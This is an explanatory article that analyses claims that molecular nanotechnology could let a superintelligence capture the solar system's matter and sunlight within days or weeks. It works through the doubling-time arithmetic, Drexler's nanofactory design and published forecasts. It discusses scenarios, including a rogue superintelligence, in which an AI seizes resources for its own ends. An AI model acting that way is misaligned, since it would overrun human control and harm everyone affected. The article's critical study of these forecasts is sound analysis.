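# Molecular Nanotechnology and the Claim That Space Resources Could Be Captured Within Days or Weeks

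## What the claim of capture within days or weeks says

Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) is a proposed technology that would use programmable molecular machines to build complex structures to atomic specification. The physicist Richard Feynman discussed building at very small scales in a 1959 lecture, and the engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in two books, *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody has built such a system, but it features prominently in forecasts about superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some writers expect a superintelligence to develop MNT early, and then to take over the solar system's matter and sunlight for its own use within days or weeks.

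In the rough scenario, a superintelligence designs a molecular machine that can copy itself and gets the first one made in a laboratory, perhaps with engineered proteins as the earliest tools. The machines keep doubling in number, and soon there are enough for a seed, a package of machines small enough to launch. A rocket carries the seed to an asteroid or to Mercury. There the machines use rock and sunlight to make more machines, along with solar collectors, computers or whatever else the superintelligence wants. Because the number of machines keeps doubling, nearly all of the growth comes at the end. Ten doublings before the machines have used up an asteroid, they have used about a thousandth of it.

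The essay *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* disputes this picture, but describes it as almost the default way to colonise space in futures that feature superintelligence. An earlier, Earthbound version of the idea is "grey goo", the runaway conversion of living matter into tiny machines. Freitas (2000) proposed calling this "global ecophagy" in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give one of the fullest statements of the fast view in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that the kind of machines Drexler analysed could double in number every hour, that inventing them is mostly a matter of thinking, and that the testing phase need not be long. Drawing on Freitas's work, they guess that replicators starting from a single machine might consume the Earth's biosphere in three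 hours or thirty days, and would almost surely not take three years. They are less definite about space. In another page of the supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the particular technologies speculative but think it very likely that the consequences of a rogue superintelligence would reach beyond Earth.

Other forecasts are slower. Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), expects MNT or near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents starts work. The slowest of these forecasts is a 2012 outline by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, reported in *How to Build a Dyson Swarm*, in which self-replicating robots mine Mercury over decades.

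The speed of capture matters because it affects whether other countries could respond in time. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so industry in space could come to dwarf industry on the ground. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that whoever takes those resources first could turn a temporary technical lead into lasting dominance without fighting anyone. They also suggest that other countries might step in against an illegal grab while they still could. They would have time to do so if capture took decades, but probably not if it took two weeks.

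### The machines

Much of what is called nanotechnology has no bearing on this claim. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the field, counts carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (DNA that folds itself into a chosen shape) and scanning tunnelling microscopes as nanotechnology but not as atomically precise manufacturing, because none of them allows programmable manufacture of large structures. Growing sales of nanotube composites are therefore not evidence that self-copying machines are near.

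Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a later, narrower term for the manufacturing at the core of MNT, the factory-style production of large objects with every atom in its specified place. Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, describes it as guiding the motion of reactive molecules to build progressively larger components. APM uses mechanosynthesis, in which the position of a tool, rather than random collision, determines where chemical bonds form or break.

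The proposed machinery changed along with the name. In 1986 Drexler wrote of very small, mobile assemblers. The later work centres on the nanofactory, a fixed APM system that runs on prepared chemicals. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler considers the analysis of MNT more uncertain than that of APM. This is a problem for the space scenario, which requires machines closer to the earlier assemblers, able to leave the factory and use the raw materials they find.

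A replicator is a machine that copies itself using the materials and energy around it, or a set of machines that can do so together even if none can alone. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces Drexler's 1986 sketch of one, which has several assembler arms, a tape of instructions and a reader for it, chemical processors and a simple computer. Drexler estimated that it would need under 150 million atoms, but allowed a billion as a margin for error. At a million atoms per second, the system would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. The book also describes a molecular manufacturing factory in which small assemblers make blocks and larger assemblers join the blocks into systems.

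Those 17 minutes are a doubling time, the time in which a replicating stock of machines doubles in mass or capacity.

Proponents rely heavily on the fact that living cells are already replicators. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many strains of algae double in ten to twenty hours on sunlight. Ribosomes, which make proteins inside cells, follow coded instructions. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that at least some kinds of APM must be possible, since one already exists in nature. But a redesigned alga would be engineered biology, and MNT here means non-biological machinery. In the space scenario, that machinery has to work without liquid water around it.

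The distinction affects how much the biological evidence can prove. Algae show that a solar-powered system can copy itself in under a day, but they do so in water with dissolved nutrients and carbon dioxide, and no known organism grows on a bare asteroid in vacuum. A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion*, a LessWrong post, argues that biological robots are probably easier to develop than proper nanotechnology and would also multiply very fast, since fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days. If so, biology could provide some of the speed that people credit to nanotechnology, at least on Earth.

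### Four intervals

Capture time is the time from the arrival of superintelligence until machines have put a stated body or share of sunlight to use. The share of sunlight usually refers to a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and together catch much of its light. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who considered a solid shell around a star mechanically impossible, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Dyson Sphere*. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* also favours an array of individual satellites over a solid shell.

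The time needed to capture space resources has four parts. The first is development, which covers designing, testing and building the first working replicator. The second is turning that laboratory replicator into a seed, a package that can survive launch, reach its target and supply itself there, and providing a vehicle to carry it. The third is travel. The fourth is replication on site, which takes the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, provided nothing else slows the growth.

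To see how these add up, suppose that development takes twelve months, the seed one month and the journey six. Suppose also that replication takes about 60 doublings, the figure the video channel Kurzgesagt gives in its source notes for surrounding the Sun with solar panels.

| Doubling time | 60 doublings | Development, seed and travel | Capture time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 60 months | 19 months | 79 months |
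| One day | 2 months | 19 months | 21 months |
| One hour | 2.5 days | 19 months | just over 19 months |

Cutting the doubling time from a month to a day saves nearly five years. Cutting it from a day to an hour saves less than two months, because the other 19 months involve no doubling on site. A superintelligence could overlap some of the work, for instance by building the rocket while it tests the replicator, so the total time might be less than the sum of the parts, but it cannot be less than the longest part.

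A doubling time of days is compatible with a capture time of years. People often confuse the two, probably because "the machines double every day" sounds like a statement about when the job will be finished.

Forecasters also start counting from different events. Cotra counts from the time when large numbers of superhuman agents are already at work. Epoch AI describes the common version of the claim as a few years from the automation of AI research. Neither event need coincide with the arrival of superintelligence as defined above, and two forecasters who agree about every machine could differ by a year or more for this reason alone.

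### Beginning and finishing

"Begins converting an asteroid" and "has converted a planet" are very different end points. A one-tonne seed has begun once it has made its first copy, which takes one doubling. It would need about 30 doublings to match the mass of an asteroid a kilometre across, which is around a billion tonnes, and about 68 to match the mass of Mercury. At one doubling a day, it would make its first copy in a day, convert the asteroid in a month and convert Mercury in ten weeks.

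The last of those figures is the least trustworthy. Steady doubling assumes that every new machine gets as much energy and sheds heat as easily as the first, which stops being true once machines crowd the planet. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* estimates that a Dyson swarm would take at least several centuries, and more likely many millennia, even with nanomachines that work perfectly. Whether or not that estimate holds up, a proponent who says the first copy could be made within days of landing and a critic who says a finished swarm is far in the future can both be right.

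From here on, "capture" means completing the conversion of a specified resource, such as a particular asteroid, a particular planet, or a given percentage of the Sun's output. Conversion starts when a replicator first copies itself successfully on site. That start may well matter most in a race, since a party whose replicators are already at work could be hard to dislodge. But evidence that conversion could start quickly is not evidence that capture could be quick.

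### The argument in five premises

The case for capture within days or weeks rests on five premises:

1. The machines are physically possible.
2. They can copy themselves in days or less.
3. They can do so from raw space material, meaning rock, metal and ice as they lie, without a supply of purified chemicals.
4. A superintelligence could develop them in days or weeks.
5. Energy, heat and travel do not impose longer times.

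The conclusion needs all five premises, and evidence for one is often used to support another. For example, Drexler's thousand-second replicator supports the second premise, if the rates are right. But it floats in a bottle of chemicals that supply both its materials and its energy, and conditions on an asteroid are very different. Someone who fully accepts the first two premises still needs a reason to accept the third.

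The fourth premise relies most heavily on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a system could run at least 10,000 times faster than a human mind. At that rate, a week holds about 190 years of thought, which makes a short design phase easy to believe. But faster thinking doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or a failed test. Epoch AI similarly finds it quite plausible that AI systems would improve very fast once AI research is automated, but treats whether enough brilliant AI workers could then build a given technology in a couple of years as a separate and neglected question. Days or weeks is a far stronger claim than a couple of years, so it needs a correspondingly better argument.

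Failure of the fifth premise would be different because better nanotechnology could not fix it. Sunlight arrives at a fixed rate per square metre, and a machine must shed its waste heat whether it is a micron or a kilometre across. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* grants the first two premises and attacks the third and fifth. One reader commented that nanomachines could provide a fast start by building larger tools, which would then do most of the digging. This seems a fair correction to the image of a planet dissolving into dust, though the same reader thought heat was the harder problem for rapid disassembly.

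The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a blog post of the same title. The scene in which nanotechnology covers the Earth within hours or days gave him a strong sense that there must be practical bottlenecks nobody has fully accounted for. Many readers will share that sense, but it is hard to assess because he does not say where the bottleneck is. A bottleneck in chemistry (premises 1 to 3) would have quite different consequences from one in testing or in sunlight.

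Capture would not necessarily be slow if the first premise were false. In the summary of the bleaker ending of AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, the AI builds up a robot industry and then launches von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that copy themselves. Nanotechnology is not mentioned. Epoch AI also point to Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, built by abundant robot labour, that could double on the scale of weeks. Without MNT, the second premise's timescale of hours would no longer hold, but its timescale of weeks might.

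## Published estimates and the arithmetic of replication

Few of the published figures in hours, days or weeks measure the capture of space resources. Some are doubling times, and others are for machines overrunning the Earth, where air, water and organic matter are readily available. Cotra's estimate of a year or two is for how long AI systems would need to invent the technology. Later discussions of dismantling a whole planet usually start from the model in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), in which the process takes 31 years.

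### Drexler's two days

The oldest of the short estimates comes from Drexler's 1986 description of a replicator that copies itself in a thousand seconds. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, Drexler notes that a bacterium takes about as long under good conditions. Because the copies also make copies, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, compared with the 36 copies it would make working alone. The machines would weigh a ton in less than a day, outweigh the Earth in less than two days, and outweigh the Sun and all the planets about four hours later.

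Drexler's arithmetic is correct. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, and going from there to the mass of the Earth takes about 138 doublings, or 38 hours at a thousand seconds each. But the two-day figure assumes that nothing limits replication. Drexler was illustrating the effect of doubling and did not expect this to happen. He adds that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before then.

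Retellings could easily drop that condition. COMPUTE! (1987), a home-computer magazine, said that the first replicator would build its offspring in about 15 minutes using "air or mud", and that after a couple of days the machines would outweigh the solar system. Replacing prepared chemicals with mud turns an illustration of exponential growth into a claim about raw materials, the third of the five premises.

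Drexler also gives much longer times for building large objects than for copying a replicator. In *Engines of Creation* he imagines a flat sheet of assembler arms, each placing a million atoms per second, the same rate as in the replicator. The sheet would need about an hour to build up the thickness of a piece of paper, and over a year to make a slab a metre thick. Faster arms might manage a metre a day, but could overheat. He gets around this by having larger machines join parts made by small ones, and describes a rocket engine growing in a vat in less than a day. So the 17-minute figure applies to a machine smaller than a cell, while a seed that mines, refines and launches material contains a lot of larger equipment. It would double only as fast as it could reproduce the essential part that takes longest to make.

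### Hours and weeks on Earth

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes its one-hour doubling time from Drexler's later book, *Nanosystems*. Yudkowsky and Soares call this figure conservative because some organisms copy themselves faster. They cite Freitas for the time needed to overrun the planet. He calculated that micron-sized machines using sunlight and the elements in air could black out the sky in under three days while consuming the biosphere.

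Yudkowsky and Soares think Freitas was wrong to treat his numbers as a limit on how fast this could happen. Drexler had cautiously assumed that a single radiation strike would disable a machine, so Freitas gave his machines heavy shielding, which made up most of their mass. Other assumptions in the calculation are too optimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat the result as a middling estimate, from which they get their range of three hours to thirty days.

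A machine a micron across weighs around 10⁻¹⁵ kg and the biosphere around 10¹⁵ kg, so one machine would need about 100 doublings to match the biosphere's mass. It would have to double every 108 seconds to finish in three hours, the low end of the range, and about every seven hours to finish in thirty days, the high end. Doubling once an hour would take roughly four days. The range is wide because nobody knows the doubling time, and anyone who doubts that machines could double in seven hours has no reason to accept even the thirty-day estimate.

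All of these times are for the Earth. In their note on the ending of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss pulling hydrogen out of stars for fuel and building computers that run on a star's whole output, but they give no dates for either. Their estimate is about the biosphere and does not support the claim that the solar system could be captured within weeks.

The phrase "days or weeks" appears in *The industrial explosion*, a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, published in May 2025 by the research organisation Forethought. They ask how fast physical industry could grow once AI can do all the thinking, and they expect three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving advice in real time, and physical output rises perhaps tenfold. In the second, robots take over the physical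 work, including making more robots, so the stock of machines begins to double without human labour. In the third, which they call nanotechnology, very small machines build a very wide range of structures. In the forum version of the note, they suggest that these "nanobots" could eventually replicate in a few days or weeks.

They expect doubling to begin much more slowly, at about once a year, and estimate this in two ways. American manufacturers add value each year worth about half of their factories and equipment, which would mean a doubling every two years, and superhuman management might shorten that by a factor of two to four. The other method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it works day and night at twice the pace of an average worker, it earns back its cost in about five months. But doubling the robot population this fast also requires new factories, and building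 those in weeks would be very expensive, which brings the estimate back to about a year. One line of the appendix instead gives "a few years". For comparison, the world's robot population took six years to double most recently.

The first of their two arguments for days or weeks is biological. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar set these aside as perhaps too simple to rebuild a modern economy and look instead at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and populations of rats, which are stronger and cleverer, can double in about six weeks.

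Epoch AI accepts this kind of comparison as proof that physical things can double very fast, but calls it weak evidence about what AI could build, because each side can choose the comparison that suits it. That seems right. The flies and rats also eat food that other organisms have made, so their doubling times leave out the time needed to produce it. An industry that starts from ore and sunlight also has to produce the equivalent of that food.

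The second part of the case uses experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to the total amount made so far. Davidson and Hadshar collect such curves for chemicals, hardware, energy and other sectors, and judge that robots would double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. They take the Earth's energy supply as the limit on production. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots at 100 watts each, and manufacturers have so far built fewer than 10⁵, which leaves room for a billionfold increase. Over that range, the slowest learning rate brings the doubling time down to a few days, and the middle one to a few hours.

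The fastest learning rate brings it to less than a second. No robot factory could do that, so at least one of the curves must fail, and there is no obvious reason to trust the others over a billionfold increase either. Davidson and Hadshar also mention that if one essential type of equipment improves more slowly than robots do, it could hold back everything else.

Even if the curves hold, doubling in days comes only after years of slower growth. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, which is the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, the three after that take nine months, and so on. The doubling time falls below a week after 18 doublings, or nearly six years. With the fastest learning rate this takes about two years, and with the slowest about ten. Davidson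 and Hadshar allow for a shortcut, in which AI develops advanced nanotechnology before this industrial growth happens. Without this shortcut, growth reaches their "days or weeks" only at the end of a process that takes years and happens entirely on Earth.

### Mercury in 31 years

Armstrong and Sandberg set out to show how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies. If this is fairly easy, it is strange that nobody has seen an alien civilisation. The six hours in their title is the time a finished Dyson swarm would need to collect enough energy to launch probes towards every galaxy within reach, and building the swarm would take far longer.

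To build it, they take Mercury apart. They say that an unpublished analysis of planetary disassembly by Robert Bradbury inspired this part of the paper. (Bradbury is better known for the "Matrioshka brain", a vast computer that runs on the output of a star.) The method is a feedback loop:

1. One square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface provides the first power.
2. A tenth of the power goes to mass drivers, which are electromagnetic launchers that throw material into space. Each kilogram needs about nine megajoules. The remaining nine tenths covers chemical processing and losses.
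3. Automated factories turn half of the planet's material into solar collectors and place them in orbit around the Sun. This takes five years.
4. The new collectors beam energy back to Mercury, with an overall efficiency of one third, and the mass drivers launch more material.

A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass spread over that area comes to 3.9 kg per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, which Armstrong and Sandberg consider ample. They calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. The final batch of material would need another five years of processing, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years.

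The paper's five years is the lag between digging up the material and having a working collector in the right orbit. Several people who discuss the paper online have mistaken it for a doubling time. If it were, 31 years would allow only six doublings, which would turn one square kilometre of panels into 64. Growing from one square kilometre to the full swarm takes about 55 doublings, or 275 years at five years each. To fit them into 31 to 36 years, the collecting area has to double every seven or eight months on average.

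The area can double that fast despite the lag because each collector launches the material for many others before the first of them arrives. Near Mercury's orbit, a square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts. A third of that reaches Mercury as useful power, and a tenth of this useful power, about 300 watts, goes to launching material. At nine megajoules per kilogram, this lifts a kilogram about every eight hours. A new square metre of collector takes nearly eight kilograms of Mercury, since only half of the material is suitable. A square metre of collector therefore launches the material for its first successor in under three days, and for about 670 successors over five years. Armstrong and Sandberg's graph has the same pattern, with power rising in five-year steps at first, as each generation arrives, and the steps gradually blurring into smooth exponential growth.

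Armstrong and Sandberg describe their assumptions as conservative, and the five-year figure probably is, but other parts of the model are generous. Only the stock of collectors has to grow. The model assumes that mines, mass drivers and factories are always available in whatever quantity the power supply can support, with no time or material spent building them. It also starts with full automation already in place, though elsewhere in the paper they expect artificial intelligence and self-replicating machines at some point in the next few millennia. Their 31 years therefore covers only replication, not development or travel. Waste heat could extend it by decades to millennia, according to thequantummilkman in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*.

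The model does not require molecular nanotechnology. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury today, at great cost, and they envisage a fully automated version. They also argue that the details matter little, because a few rounds of mining, processing and placing will complete the swarm as long as the feedback loop works. This is true if the question is whether the swarm can be finished within a human lifetime, but whether it takes thirty years or thirty weeks depends almost entirely on the details, above all on how long each round takes.

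### From doubling time to capture time

If a seed is already in place and the doubling time stays constant, the time to convert a body is

**replication time = doubling time × log₂(final mass ÷ seed mass)**

The logarithm is the number of doublings. The formula leaves out development, the seed and travel, so it gives the most favourable case for fast capture.

For Mercury, the final mass is 3.3 × 10²³ kg. A seed of 10⁹ kg (a million tonnes) has to grow by a factor of 3.3 × 10¹⁴, which takes about 48 doublings. A one-kilogram seed needs about 78, and Drexler's single replicator of a billion atoms would need about 134.

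| Doubling time | Seed of 10⁹ kg (48 doublings) | Seed of 1 kg (78 doublings) | One billion-atom replicator (134 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 13 hours | 22 hours | 37 hours |
| One hour | 2 days | 3 days | 5½ days |
| One day | 48 days | 78 days | 4½ months |
| One week | 11 months | 18 months | 2½ years |
| One month | 4 years | 6½ years | 11 years |
| One year | 48 years | 78 years | 134 years |

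If the doubling time is measured in days, capture takes months. With a doubling time of three days, which is fast even for fruit flies, converting Mercury would take almost five months from a million-tonne seed and almost eight from a one-kilogram seed. To finish within four weeks of landing, the million-tonne seed would have to double every 14 hours and the kilogram seed every eight and a half. To finish within one week, the larger seed would have to double about every three and a half hours and the smaller about every two. Superintelligence could therefore convert a planet in weeks only if doubling times were well under a day. Drexler's figures are that short, and so is the one-hour doubling time that Yudkowsky and Soares use. Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time of "days or weeks" would be too long even if it applied from the first day and on bare rock.

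Making the seed a billion times lighter adds only about 30 doublings, or a month at one doubling a day. Proponents can therefore reasonably say that launch capacity is not much of an obstacle. One rocket carrying a one-kilogram replicator would do nearly as well as an enormous fleet, if a working replicator can be made that light.

The size of the target matters just as little. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that most of each collector could be film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by a network of stiffer struts. If the struts weighed almost nothing, the swarm would need about one five-hundredth of the material, and therefore nine fewer doublings. At one doubling a month, the million-tonne seed would then take a little over three years instead of four.

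The total time is proportional to the doubling time, so a tenfold error in the doubling time produces a tenfold error in the total. A tenfold error in the seed mass or the final mass adds or removes just over three doublings. Two forecasters can therefore disagree greatly about the seed mass and still reach similar totals, but changing the doubling time from a day to a month changes the total from seven weeks to four years.

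The formula also assumes that all output goes into making more machines. A superintelligence that wanted computers or spacecraft before the end would have to slow its growth to make them. If it diverted half of the machines' output throughout, the doubling time and the whole project would both take twice as long. The sensible plan is to make only copies until near the end and then switch to the final product, which adds little time as long as the copies can make that product themselves.

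### One month, two answers

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, has used a doubling time of one month in two online discussions of how fast machines could dismantle Mercury. In one he concluded that the job might take six months, and in the other about four years.

Kokotajlo got the six-month estimate by scaling down Armstrong and Sandberg's result. He recalled, with some hesitation, that they had used a doubling time of five years and got about 30 years. A doubling time of one month is a sixtieth as long, which gives six months. By the same reasoning, a six-month doubling time gave him three years. But this treats the lag as a doubling time, which implies that Mercury is only six doublings, or a factor of 64, away from the seed.

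Kokotajlo calculated the second answer from the masses of the colony and Mercury, in a 2025 exchange with Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space. A starting colony of 10⁹ kg has to grow by about 14 orders of magnitude to match Mercury. That takes 46 to 48 doublings, depending on the rounding, or about four years at one doubling a month. The answer is correct for that doubling time if heat is ignored, as Kokotajlo says he does.

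On whether industry could double in a month, he points out that grass grows at about that rate and that car factories produce about their own weight in cars every year. The car factory is perhaps the better comparison for mining machinery, and it supports a doubling time of a year more readily than a month. A car factory also produces cars rather than a second factory, and it starts from finished steel.

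Stone estimated that building a full Dyson swarm from asteroids would take between 20 and 60 years. Stone rebuilt Armstrong and Sandberg's model and tried versions with orbits closer to the Sun, different construction times and an added allowance for refining, but described the range as a subjective opinion. If Stone's swarm needed the same 55 doublings as Armstrong and Sandberg's, it would double about every four months at the fast end of the range and every 13 months at the slow end. Kokotajlo expects a doubling time much shorter than a year, and this is the main difference between Kokotajlo's view and Stone's.

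Stone's reply also called the five years "essentially the doubling time" and agreed that it was far too long for an economy with advanced AI. Stone thought that turning asteroid material into collectors might take days to weeks, but that a shortage of some rare material, such as an ingredient for onboard computers or the argon for ion thrusters, could limit the rate instead.

It is worth working out what a shorter lag would do in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, because the gain is smaller than simple scaling suggests. Let each square metre of collector launch the material for *k* new square metres a year, and let these start work after a lag of *L* years. Once growth has settled down, its yearly rate *r* satisfies

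**r = k × e^(−rL)**

and the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ *r*. On their assumptions *k* is about 135. A lag of five years then gives a doubling time of eight and a half months, so that 55 doublings take 39 years, close to the 36 that their own figures imply. With a lag of one year, the area doubles every ten weeks and the swarm takes between ten and eleven years. With a lag of one month it doubles every 12 days and takes about 21 months.

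So a lag sixty times shorter makes the project only about 22 times faster. With a five-year lag, a collector launches the material for some 670 successors before the first one starts work, but with a one-month lag it launches enough for only 11. As the lag shrinks further, the energy supply becomes the limit. If the factories could turn rock into orbiting collectors instantly, the collector area would still take almost two days to double, and the swarm would take about three and a half months. Lighter collectors would shorten that time because each would take less energy to launch. With collectors as heavy as Armstrong and Sandberg's, faster manufacturing alone would not complete the swarm in weeks.

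## How atomically precise manufacturing would work and why it might be fast

Machines could convert a planet in weeks only if they doubled in hours. The main technical argument that they could is in Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which sets out a design for a desktop nanofactory that would turn a solution of simple chemicals into about a kilogram of solid product every hour.

### From molecules to a finished object

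The factory runs on small organic molecules dissolved in a liquid. Freitas (2006), imagining a nanofactory in almost every home, suggests acetylene or propane from a gas pipe. These molecules supply carbon and hydrogen, which the factory turns into diamondoid, a family of stiff materials with the dense, strong bonding of diamond. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research effort that Freitas and Merkle began in 2000, accepted that a molecular manufacturing system could also build with DNA or other biological polymers. But its products could not come close to diamondoid in strength or stiffness.

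The factory first sorts molecules from a liquid, using rotors set in the wall between the liquid and the factory's interior. The rotors have pockets around their rims that each bind one kind of molecule. A pocket fills on the liquid side, turns to face the interior, and empties when a rod pushes the molecule out. The wrong molecule will sometimes get through, so Drexler places several rotors in a row. If each rotor let through one wrong molecule in a thousand, five in a row would let through one in a million billion.

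Other machinery then loads each molecule onto a tool and makes it reactive. In a liquid, the reactive molecule would bond to almost anything it touched, so the tool operates in a vacuum and brings the molecule only to the place where the design requires a bond. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, describes the precision as finer than a nanometre. Open Philanthropy's list of the claims in *Nanosystems* puts it at about 0.1 nanometres, less than the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond.

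Two kinds of machine make the bonds. In a mill, belts and rollers carry tools and workpieces past each other and press them together at a fixed point. Each station always makes the same bond, so mills are fast and waste little energy, but they cannot easily switch to a different product. The other kind is a programmable arm, which can make bonds in different places. Drexler's arm is 100 nanometres long and 30 wide. According to Freitas and Merkle, it has 49 parts and about 4 million atoms, not counting its base and controls. The arm is thick for its length to keep it stiff, because heat makes every part vibrate and a more flexible arm would move far enough to make bonds in the wrong place.

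In Drexler's description, the arm would complete about a million operations a second. Slowed down more than 400 million times, it would hardly seem to move, and would take minutes to fetch and position each new tool. The tools hold small groups of atoms by chemical bonds. In a recent article, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler blames an old and bitter controversy on the mistaken idea that tiny fingers would pick up single atoms.

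A single arm placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to build one gram of material, as Phoenix (2003) calculates in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. The factory therefore needs an enormous number of devices working at once, and a way to combine what they make. Drexler's solution, called convergent assembly, is to have larger machines join the blocks that smaller ones make. In Freitas and Merkle's version, mills make blocks up to a micron across, and arms of increasing size join them into larger ones.

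The factory has ten stages, which is enough because the number of pieces multiplies at each one. If robots built a car from a thousand pieces, and smaller robots had built each piece from a thousand smaller ones, ten such levels would reach from the car down to molecules. The finished object, about 20 centimetres across, leaves through an opening that keeps air and dirt out of the interior.

### Why small machines are fast

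A shorter arm has less distance to cover in each movement, so at the same speed, an arm a tenth as long makes ten times as many movements per second. In general, an arm of length *L* moving at speed *v* works at a frequency proportional to *v* ÷ *L*.

Output per kilogram of machinery rises in the same proportion. The mass of the arm and the mass of the part it can handle both shrink with the cube of the arm's length, so a small arm places the same fraction of its own weight with each movement as a large one. It just does so more often. Take a 100-kilogram factory robot with a metre-long arm that places a one-kilogram part every second, and shrink it until the arm is 100 nanometres long:

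| | Metre-long arm | 100-nanometre arm |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 metre per second | 1 metre per second |
| Operations per second | 1 | 10 million |
| Part placed, as a share of the robot's weight | 1% | 1% |
| Time to place its own weight in parts | 100 seconds | 10 microseconds |

The small arm is ten million times shorter, so a kilogram of small robots processes ten million times as much material per second as a kilogram of large ones. Freitas and Merkle quote a 2003 debate in which Drexler gave the same rule: making moving parts a million times smaller multiplies both their frequency and a factory's output per unit of mass by a million.

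A shorter arm can move as fast as a longer one because acceleration can rise as length falls. If the material carries the same stress at every size, the available force shrinks with the square of the length, but the mass shrinks with the cube. At the same speed, the shorter arm covers its shorter distance in proportionately less time. These rules treat matter as continuous, and Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, doubts that they are reliable at the nanoscale.

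Drexler's own arm is much slower than the one in the table. It completes one million operations a second instead of ten million, and each operation adds only one or a few atoms, far less than a hundredth of the arm's weight. With its supports, the arm contains about ten million atoms. If it adds one atom at a time, it needs about ten seconds to place its own weight. That is a million times longer than simple scaling suggests, but still ten times faster than the factory robot.

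Designers cannot keep gaining speed by shrinking the arm. In discussing a related design, Freitas and Merkle point out that smaller positioning devices are less stiff and therefore less accurate, and that errors in reading control signals rise steeply as the device shrinks. Heat is also a problem, because machinery that works faster for its size gives off more heat for its size.

The larger arms in the upper stages of the factory are slower, but they have much less to do. An arm that joins a thousand pieces in an hour has 3.6 seconds for each one. In 1996 Freitas proposed a general rule, which Freitas and Merkle repeat, that a replicator works most efficiently on parts about the same size as its own. A robot made of centimetre-sized parts, for example, wastes time if it first has to assemble them from something smaller. By this rule, a machine that starts from molecules should itself have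 molecule-sized parts.

### Copying a factory in an hour

A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Placing them all within an hour, at one atom per operation, would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ of Drexler's arms, which would weigh two or three grams in total. This is only a rough check, because Drexler would have mills do most of the work. The arms alone could assemble their own weight in ten seconds, but the factory takes an hour because it also has to reproduce the other 99.7 per cent of its weight, which includes the sorting machinery, cooling channels, computers and larger arms.

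The factory calculation in *Nanosystems* uses devices that run at about a million cycles a second, as Rintamaki notes. This is far below the billion cycles a second that the book claims some nanoscale machinery could reach.

The factory would give off 1.1 kilowatts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* puts the heat from working nanoscale arms at about a megawatt per kilogram, so two or three grams of them would produce two or three kilowatts, roughly in line with the factory's figure. Drexler proposes removing the heat by pumping a coolant through the machinery. The coolant would be a liquid such as pentane, with 40 per cent of its volume made up of tiny capsules of ice that absorb heat as they melt. A cubic metre of it can absorb 120 megajoules, so the desktop factory would need less than ten millilitres a second. Drexler calculates that the method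 could even cool a cubic centimetre of machinery that gave off 100 kilowatts.

Errors have to be very rare because each block contains so many bonds. Drexler calculated that the arm might make only one mistake in 10¹⁵ operations. A cube of diamond one micron across has about 1.8 × 10¹¹ atoms, so at one operation per atom, about one block in 6,000 would contain a mistake. In an earlier popular account, Drexler gave the error rate as one in 10¹², which would put a mistake in about one block in six.

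A factory that can make every kind of part it contains can copy itself in the time it takes to produce its own weight. If such a factory weighs one kilogram and makes a kilogram an hour, it can build a second factory in an hour, so the number of factories doubles about once an hour.

The condition about parts matters a great deal because each station in a mill performs only one operation, and Phoenix points out that nobody has worked out how many different stations it would take to make all the parts of a factory. The set could be large and hard to design. *Nanosystems* also opens with a list of claims that is more cautious than the one-hour figure, saying that production systems can double in under 10,000 seconds, or about two and three quarter hours. Rintamaki sees nothing very unusual in the mathematics but reserves judgement because nobody is close to building a convergent assembly system.

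### Phoenix's slower factory

Chris Phoenix, then director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, wanted a simpler design with more engineering detail. Phoenix assumed that a fabricator already existed, a device 200 nanometres across that can make a block about as big as itself, and worked out what else a factory would need.

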